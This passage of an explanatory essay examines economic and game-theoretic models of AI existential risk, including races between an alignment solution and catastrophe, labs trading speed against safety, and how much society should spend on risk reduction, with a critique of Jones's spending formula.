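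The respondents were volunteers from online forums where people already worry about AI. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* called the data "essentially a glorified survey of rationalists", referring to the community that gathers on those forums. Bates admits that respondents understood the word "Alignment" in different ways. The race model also assumes that respondents who left the alignment date blank believed a solution is impossible. Some of their comments supported this, but the survey had no question about it.

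The model also doesn't link the date of a solution to safety investment. Its author acknowledges that progress might be limited by money or expertise instead of time, and that a solution might come in several steps. In a trial version, a reliable test for misalignment also counted as a rescue if it came before AI had gained much power. This moved a good deal more probability from catastrophe to safety. There is also dispute over whether "solved" is a real end state.

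### When AI drives both dates

The London calculation sampled the solution date and the catastrophe date independently, and a reader quickly objected that the two were very unlikely to be independent. More capable AI brings catastrophe closer, but researchers can also use it to study alignment.

With constant rates, AI progress doesn't change the odds that the solution comes first if it multiplies both rates by the same factor. If it doubles both a and b, the solution still comes first 67 percent of the time, only sooner. If it doubles the solution rate to 8 percent but quadruples the catastrophe rate to 8 percent, the chance drops to 50 percent. There is some reason to fear that AI progress will raise the catastrophe rate more than the solution rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, covers a report by the evaluator METR that AI research and development is accelerating, and in the same week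 notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

The solution rate may also stay close to zero until AI is very advanced. A respondent to the *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, the questionnaire behind the race model, doubted that anyone would solve alignment without AGI, because experimenting on AI systems speeds up the research so much. If so, a solution before AGI is very unlikely, and the relevant race is to find one after AGI arrives but before a catastrophe.

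Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan that depends on alignment research finding a solution in time. If the world fails to agree on a global pause, the leading AI companies that take alignment seriously would stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead over the next competitor to work on alignment with the help of their most advanced systems. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one in those circumstances.

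If such systems raised the solution rate to one expected solution per year, a six-month lead would give a 39 percent chance of a solution, and a two-month lead only 15 percent. A twenty-year global pause, with research at the older rate of 4 percent a year, would give 55 percent. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much the advanced systems help and whether researchers can trust that help.

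### Recent forecasts

The dates from 2022 are now outdated. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they might not.

Most recent alignment forecasts address narrower questions than when a solution will arrive. In late 2024, the 211 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* put the chance of a solution before weak AGI at 1 percent. The control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as restricting what an AI can do (Metaculus, *AI safety and timelines*). A solution could still come after weak AGI but before the point of real danger, so the forecast does not imply a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

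Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* is about aligning superintelligence and has a deadline of June 2027, about when OpenAI's four-year programme was due to end. In mid-2026 its 218 forecasters also put the chance at 1 percent. The small prediction market *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* showed a 21 percent chance that OpenAI would say publicly before 2030 that it knows how to align a superintelligence safely. Both questions depend on what OpenAI says about its own work.

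Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) forecasts the share of experts who will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The median forecast was 30 percent in early 2025, 41 percent that September and 20 percent by mid-2026. Only a few dozen people took part, so these swings may mean little. The forecast is also about expert opinion, and if 20 percent of experts are satisfied, they could be mistaken and alignment still unsolved.

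*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that about 125 alignment researchers generally did not think the field was on track for a solution before AGI. Opinions have since diverged. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because current strategies seemed good enough, and that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency now puts extinction risk at 5–8 percent, down from 40–50 percent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large safety investments could bring it down to 7 percent.

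Forecasts of catastrophe are more systematic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which is a different event from losing control of AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. These figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards, so a constant b does not fit the experts' forecasts.

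All these forecasts have the usual problems of expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially, that optimists about AI may be overrepresented, and that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI. Nobody has a track record in predicting when alignment will be solved either.

In the formula, b is the rate of catastrophe while alignment remains unsolved. The experts' 0.2 percent is a forecast for a world in which safety research continues and may succeed. If they expect it to succeed, their figure is lower than b, and using it in the formula gives too high a chance that the solution comes first. With b set to 0.2 percent, even a solution rate of 1 percent a year would give an 83 percent chance.

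## Speed against safety in a race to build AGI

The previous section described a race between two dates and left out developers' choices about how long to spend on safety. A developer that spends longer on safety may lose to a rival that doesn't, so competition affects both how much safety research gets done before anyone deploys AGI and how much a given budget for that research achieves.

### Cutting corners to get ahead

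*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

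Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

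The race is more dangerous if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader can then be only as cautious as its lead allows. That lead averages one third, so the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1 picks a safety level of 0.3. If the companies all pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the leader picks 0.6. Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining the pledge, and gain most when the race is most dangerous.

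In this model, a team chooses its chance of disaster directly, and a lower chance slows the team down. The model doesn't include research, so it can't show what a larger research budget would achieve.

### Why a shared loss may not deter anyone

In Tan's model, safety takes developers time, and after τ years of research the chance of alignment, π, is 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.2 a year, five years of research give a 63 percent chance. Doubling λ raises it to 86 percent, but if a rival's progress then halves the time available, the chance falls back to 63 percent.

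How long developers wait depends on a pre-emption game, in which two players each decide whether to deploy first. The leader pays a cost I and, if its AGI is aligned, receives most of the value V. The follower receives a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero because the first AGI could make its owner dominant. If the AGI is misaligned, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

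follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player does better by leading whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). The size of the catastrophe, D, doesn't affect this choice because the expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not the player leads.

It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile, because the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Within it, players deploy despite expecting a loss, because they expect a larger one if the rival deploys first.

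Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a catastrophe would cost each player $20 trillion, the follower receives nothing, and π is 63 percent. Players then race to deploy once AGI is worth $1.6 trillion, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above $13 trillion. At a value of $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $5.2 trillion and the follower $7.4 trillion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $40 trillion instead, players still start racing at $1.6 trillion, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above $25 trillion.

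The race gets worse when a player believes its own AGI is safer than a rival's, because this gives it an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this extra reason a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two AGIs' chances of being aligned. In the example, a player who thinks its AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be aligned gains a premium of $1 trillion. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if AGI had no commercial value.

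The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys with the same chance of alignment, so waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. But if both players wait another year, the chance of alignment rises from 63 to 70 percent and each one's expected loss falls by $1.3 trillion. A player who thinks the rival might also wait therefore has a reason to hold back, and that reason gets stronger as D grows. Tan's answer is that the race has already begun and a rival will accelerate by default.

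Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let each state's choice change the risk. Two states either race toward superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with moderate technological uncertainty, their formulas give the following results:

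- If C is below about 0.76, both states race.
- If C is between 0.76 and 2.2, each does best to copy the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- If C is above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does.

These models give opposite predictions about a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe. Tan expects a warning shot to have little effect on the race, or even to speed it up through the saviour premium. Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium becomes more likely if anything convinces governments that losing control would be very harmful. Their result depends on the optimistic assumption that a pause removes all the risk. Tan's result depends on neither player believing that restraint could be mutual, which seems too strong an assumption for two governments that can talk to each other and monitor compute. Fudenberg and Koh also find conditions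 under which self-interested firms pause.

Tan's winner-takes-all assumption can also be disputed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If the follower receives 30 percent of the value, players in the example start deploying at $4 trillion instead of $1.6 trillion. The suicide region disappears only when the follower's share reaches 47 percent.

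Tan's other remedy is a financial liability that only the leader faces, so it does not cancel out. To close the region, it would have to be twice D, or $40 trillion, which Tan concedes nobody could post. A liability of $5 trillion would raise the point at which players deploy to $4.5 trillion. Because nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, the leader would have to post the money before deployment and would forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification.

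### Paying for faster safety research

A higher λ improves the odds in this race, but by less than the formula suggests, because players deploy sooner when they think AGI is safer. Tan does not work out a deployment date, but one can be added by assuming that AGI is worth $0.5 trillion today, that its value grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, and that the follower receives nothing. At λ = 0.2, the players then deploy after 4.2 years with a 57 percent chance of alignment. Doubling λ would raise the chance to 81 percent if the date stayed the same. But the players would deploy after 3.3 years, so the chance rises only to 74 percent, a gain of 17 percentage points instead of 24.

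*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar offset in a gradual model. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. At the higher productivity levels Gan tries, the speed-up cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

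Kapelko, building on Tan's model, proposes a way to raise λ without government compulsion. A broker would arrange deals in which AI labs share compute, data and research results, and would charge a fee on each deal to fund alignment research. Sharing makes the labs' AGI more valuable and so brings deployment forward. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from that speed-up.

Because λ rises as the fund grows, the chance of alignment depends on the rate added up over the whole period:

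π(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

Kapelko uses a "myopic" shortcut for much of the paper to match Tan's notation. The shortcut applies the latest rate to all earlier years, which overstates π. Kapelko checks the central claims with the integral.

The shortcut of applying the latest rate to the whole period can also make the suicide region seem to close earlier than it does. The region closes when (1 − π)D falls to IS/(1 − 2S). If the follower's share is 10 percent and the costs are as before, closing it requires a 99.4 percent chance of alignment. If λ rises by 0.08 a year from zero, the integral gives a wait of 11.3 years, while the shortcut gives 8. Doubling the fund's income shortens the wait by less than a third. If the follower receives nothing, no amount of research closes the region, because any remaining risk keeps it open.

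The players are unlikely to wait that long. If AGI's value grows as in the earlier example, they deploy after 4.8 years with a 60 percent chance of alignment. Kapelko recognises this danger and concludes that the scheme must start before AI capabilities advance very far.

Labs might also refuse to pay, because the fee could exceed their gains from sharing. Kapelko assumes that those gains far exceed any reasonable fee. If two labs have AGI projects worth $2 trillion each, a deal that makes both 5 percent more valuable produces a total gain of $200 billion. With λ at 0.2, five years of research and the same growth rate, Kapelko's formula gives a fee of about $490 billion, so the labs would decline. A lower fee might persuade them, but it would no longer cover the harm from faster deployment. A voluntary scheme is therefore least likely to attract labs when a catastrophe would do the most harm.

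### More competitors, more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the "conditional" risk, the chance of doom given that AGI arrives. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher conditional risk.

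Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, the number of firms below which achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff. Above it, the expected payoff is negative, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This is close to Tan's suicide region, except that here the number of firms determines whether racing is worthwhile.

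Giving every firm more resources lowers the conditional risk below the same critical size and raises it above that size. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of winning now instead of staying in the race, so the benefit of speed is the difference in value between those two outcomes. Extra resources for everyone bring AGI closer, which raises the value of staying in the race if the firm expects to gain from AGI's arrival and lowers it if the firm expects to lose.

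Suppose a firm discounts the future at 5 percent a year and expects to gain $100 billion on average when somebody builds AGI. If AGI arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year, staying in the race is worth $67 billion. Doubling everyone's speed raises this to $80 billion, so the firm has $13 billion less to gain from winning immediately and can devote a larger share of its resources to safety. If the firm instead expects to lose $100 billion on average, doubling everyone's speed lowers the value of staying in the race from minus $67 billion to minus $80 billion. The firm then has $13 billion more to gain from winning immediately, so it shifts toward speed.

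A cap on compute could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded market and more dangerous in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A regulator would find it difficult to know which side of the critical size the industry is on, since that depends on how likely and how harmful doom is. Extra resources also bring AGI sooner in every case, leaving less time for other precautions even where the conditional risk falls.

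Gan quantifies the effect of competition during takeoff, the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outclasses top human experts. In this scenario, every lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety and chooses how much to put into capability research.

| Labs | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
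| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The shared loss doesn't cancel here, because a lab that slows down reduces the total danger. With three labs, each takes account of a third of the danger that its speed would create if the other two matched it. A lab that slows down also risks losing the commercial prize, so it accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, and most of the difference between the two thresholds comes from the prize.

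These figures are mainly illustrative, because Gan assumed that three racing labs would devote half their compute to capability research and then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can even make a disaster less likely. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough to win while being careful.

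Requiring labs to use more compute for safety reduces risk less when they remain free to race. In Gan's model, if every lab has to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

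It is less clear whether one lab can slow the others by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to safety by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. If the prize is small by that comparison, they speed up. A larger slowdown does make them slow down, but only partly.

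### If time cannot make alignment certain

Tan and Kapelko assume that π approaches 100 percent if research continues for long enough. Armstrong and colleagues similarly let a team achieve complete safety, and Roussel and colleagues let a pause remove all risk. If alignment in the strict sense may have no solution, π cannot rise above q, the probability that it is solvable. π could also have a ceiling for more ordinary reasons, for instance if developers sometimes apply a sound method badly.

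If the chance of alignment had a ceiling of 70 percent, Kapelko's proof that a growing fund eventually closes the suicide region would no longer hold. In the example where the follower gets a 10 percent share, the region closes only at a 99.4 percent chance of alignment, so even a ceiling of 99 percent would be too low. Closing the region would then require changing the payoffs, such as by increasing the liability or, under the 70 percent ceiling, raising the follower's share to at least 46 percent.

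A ceiling on the chance of alignment would also make waiting less useful. At λ = 0.2, a sixth year of research adds 6.7 percentage points to that chance without a ceiling and 4.7 points with one at 70 percent. In Tan's winner-takes-all example, AGI costs $1 trillion. Without a ceiling, enough research would make any AGI worth more than that a good bet. With the ceiling, no pause for research, however long, would make an AGI worth less than $10 trillion a good bet.

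The ceiling restrains the players themselves much less. After five years of research, it lowers the chance of alignment from 63 to 44 percent. The value at which deployment has a positive expected payoff rises from $13 trillion to $27 trillion, but the value at which the players start deploying rises only from $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion.

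## How much a country should spend to lower the risk

Developers in a race weigh safety against their own chance of winning. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) instead asks what society as a whole should be willing to pay. He considers a one-time danger that AI kills everyone, either because people misuse it or because nobody can control it. This danger is broader than misalignment, and the spending would cover more than alignment research.

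### What it is worth to avoid a 1 percent risk

When US agencies write safety rules, they value a life saved at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. By the same method, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk is worth $30,000 a person, or about 35 percent of a year's GDP. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

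These sums are the value of removing the risk completely. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much, so the case for spending depends on how much risk the money removes.

### From spending to remaining risk

Suppose a country spends a share s of its GDP on safety every year for T years, after which the danger either strikes or passes. Slightly rearranged, Jones's formula for the remaining risk is

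δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Ts).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The exponent, Ts, is total spending in years of GDP.

In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or one year's GDP in total, lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Spending another year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent. The model is gradual, and in the baseline no amount of spending brings the risk below 0.5 percent. Alignment can then be "solved" only in the looser sense, and only if people will tolerate at least that much risk.

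The country should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it adds in protection. In Jones's model, that happens when

(1 − ξ)^(−Ts) = −T ln(1 − ξ) × φδ₀V × (1 − s)².

V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times annual consumption per person. Jones reduces this by a quarter because an average 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives. He then discounts the result at 1 percent a year over those ten years, which leaves about 122. The factor (1 − s)² reflects that each further dollar spent is a greater loss to people as their consumption falls.

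With the baseline numbers, the right-hand side is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)², or 4.23 × (1 − s)². Both sides equal about 3 when s is 15.8 percent. Jones therefore recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

Other assumptions give different recommendations:

| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
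| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the fraction eliminated by spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99 percent. The average recommendation was to spend 8.1 percent of GDP a year. Jones's headline result is that the recommendation was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. These figures don't count the welfare of future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

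In 33 percent of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of protection. For example, Jones recommends spending nothing if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other parameters are at their baseline values.

### A mismatch in the units

On a simple calculation, the baseline recommendation of spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs nearly four times what the protection is worth. The spending adds up to 1.58 years of income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.4 years of income. Even eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth only 0.6 years of income, or 6 percent of GDP a year for a decade.

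The formula appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. Dividing V by T puts both in the same units and lowers the baseline figure from 4.23 to 0.42. The first dollar then buys only 42 cents' worth of protection, so the best amount to spend is zero.

Dividing V by ten has the same effect on the formula as dividing the initial risk by ten. The recommendation to spend 15.8 percent is therefore correct for an initial risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. If the calculation also counts one future generation, even a 1 percent risk justifies spending 2.7 percent of GDP.

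By a rough calculation, only about 15 percent of the simulations would still justify any spending after the correction. About half would in another version Jones ran, where the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent. The claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP, without counting future generations, does not hold for risks of 0 to 2 percent.

People who think the danger is greater can still justify large budgets. The median estimates of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers would be high enough, although they are not specific to the coming decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of the risk under rapid AI progress comes to about 2 percent per decade, just below the break-even point, and it includes disasters that would not kill everyone.

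### How much protection the money buys

Jones offers no measurements of how well safety spending works. Jones calls it "plausible" that raising spending by 1 percent would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level, and assumes the baseline values of φ and ξ. In a slide from August 2025, Jones acknowledges the gap, describing the value-of-life argument as incomplete until one knows how effective mitigation is. Gan makes the same complaint about safety research in general.

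There is a little evidence on what share of the risk can be removed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations would lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. That is a cut of nearly half, close to Jones's baseline for what unlimited money could achieve. But it is an opinion about what would happen, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much the efforts would cost.

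The price of reducing the risk matters more. Jones's baseline assumes that halving the removable risk takes a year's GDP, spread over ten years at about $3.1 trillion a year. A budget of $1 billion a year would then eliminate only about 0.02 percent of the removable risk. By contrast, in the earlier breakthrough example, $1 billion a year gave a 39 percent chance of solving alignment within ten years, and $1.4 billion a year would give an even chance.

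The table below varies only the price of protection. It keeps Jones's 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed, and puts costs and benefits in the same units.

| Cost of halving the removable risk, per year for ten years | Best amount to spend per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | $14 billion | 0.50% |
| $10 billion | $70 billion | 0.50% |
| $100 billion | $370 billion | 0.54% |
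| $300 billion | $620 billion | 0.62% |
| $1 trillion | $360 billion | 0.89% |
| $3.1 trillion (Jones's baseline) | nothing | 1.00% |

The best budget is largest when safety is moderately expensive. If safety is very cheap, the country soon removes nearly all the risk it can and has no reason to spend more. If it is very expensive, the country should spend the money on something else. A small recommended budget can therefore mean either that safety research works extremely well or that it hardly works at all, though the budget is far more valuable in the first case.

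For a 1 percent risk, the break-even price is about $1.3 trillion a year. Some spending is worthwhile if a decade of spending at that rate or less would halve the removable risk. This threshold is high enough that someone who thinks safety research is even modestly productive should conclude that a serious safety budget is worth the money. It is much harder to say how large the budget should be, because prices that differ by a factor of a hundred seem possible.

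The best amount to spend also depends on the formula used to relate spending to risk. In Jones's model, the first dollar removes the most risk, but only a limited amount, so the best amount to spend can be zero. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the first dollars spent on a neglected problem are extremely productive, so some spending is nearly always justified.

Jones also assumes that money turns into protection within the period, however quickly the country spends it. $310 billion would pay for 620,000 researchers at $500,000 a year each, and training that many could take much of the decade. Buying computing power is faster, but it helps only if researchers know which experiments to run. If much of the money arrives before anyone can use it well, protection costs more than a formula based on total spending would predict.

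### Growing richer and growing safer

Jones's model covers a single dangerous period, while other work covers centuries of advancing technology and rising wealth. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that we may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. In that case, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run.

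In the 2020 model, the hazard rate of an existential catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is the output of a safety sector (not the cumulative hazard), and δ̄ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the danger and safety output lowers it. Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β), so if ε is larger than β, an economy that grows evenly becomes more dangerous. Society can respond by moving workers and scientists into safety. But if ε is much larger than β, Aschenbrenner finds that it may be impossible to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

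One objection is that consumption is a poor measure of the danger. It suits climate change better than AI, because consumption produces emissions, whereas the danger from AI comes from new technology. Moving people into safety work may also achieve little until better safety methods exist. Some safety technologies are also dangerous themselves; for example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

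Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced this equation with one in which technology itself raises the hazard:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A is the level of technology, which also sets how much society could consume. The policy choice x is the share of that amount society actually consumes, and the rest is spent on safety or lost to restrictions on risky technology. In the model, β must be greater than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A while halving x leaves consumption unchanged and halves the hazard.

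A planner chooses x by weighing consumption now against the value of the future. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and survival is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed in the 1950s that income inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Others later proposed the same pattern for pollution.

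Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough, which depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. γ must be greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of consumption is worth less than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. If technology then grows at 2 percent a year, consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 percent, because the rest goes to safety, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years.

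In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. The planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard starts to fall. They call this a potentially unappealing feature and trace it to the shape of the hazard function when x is close to 1, where the first dollar has only a limited effect, as in Jones's formula. They chose α and β partly to make the illustration clear, so the 25 years are not a forecast.

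### Why faster technology could lower the risk

If each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe, moving through the levels faster reduces the time spent exposed to that risk. In the simulation, a sudden jump of ten years' progress removes ten years of risk and raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because even a small constant risk eventually leads to one if it continues forever.

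That argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with existing ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Developing the same technologies twice as fast then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1) if policy doesn't change in response. The risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. A good policy response makes acceleration more likely to lower the risk, but does not guarantee it.

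The result also assumes that everything speeds up together. In another of their examples, the hazard at time t is A multiplied by a safety factor that falls on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A instead grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard has no limit and the chance of survival is zero. AI resembles this second case if capabilities accelerate while alignment research continues at its old pace. The general argument for growth is therefore a poor argument against pacing AI, since pacing slows one dangerous technology without slowing the others.

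Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of a sensible planner. The same reasoning would predict a world without nuclear arsenals, since nobody acting for all of humanity would build them. Safety is a global public good, so each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. Even rich rivals may take risks because they fear falling behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who objects that people often assert the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of their model, and they believe the current one withstands his criticism.

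In a later version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more cautious about speed. They look for the growth rate that minimises total risk and find that it is typically positive and may well be high. Growth faster than that rate involves a trade-off between consumption and safety. They don't estimate the rate for AI in either version.

### Recommended and actual spending

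Actual spending has been tiny compared with Jones's recommendations. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing it. That figure covers every kind of existential risk, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the amount spent on AI was smaller still. Jones's 1 percent of US GDP is about 3,100 times Ord's figure.

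Spending on AI safety may have grown a great deal since 2020, but it would have to be a thousand times Ord's total to reach even the $100 billion a year that Jones calls straightforward to justify. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Spending $100 million would be too much only at the most pessimistic price in the table above.

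But the two figures count different things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out both the income lost to regulation and work that also serves other purposes, such as ordinary disease control. Jones's Covid comparison consists almost entirely of lost output. On that broader measure, the income an AI company gives up by delaying a model counts as safety spending, and a long pause could cost more than all research grants combined.

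AI companies' safety efforts are even harder to compare, because companies tend to describe them as shares of compute, as OpenAI did in its 20 percent pledge. If a company used $20 billion of compute a year and put 5 percent of it into safety, the share in Gan's illustrative lab, it would spend $1 billion, ten times Ord's worldwide total. Some of that would go to work that makes products more reliable, which the company might have paid for anyway. Only the extra protection matters for a comparison with Jones's recommendations, and readers cannot work out how much there is from a budget total.

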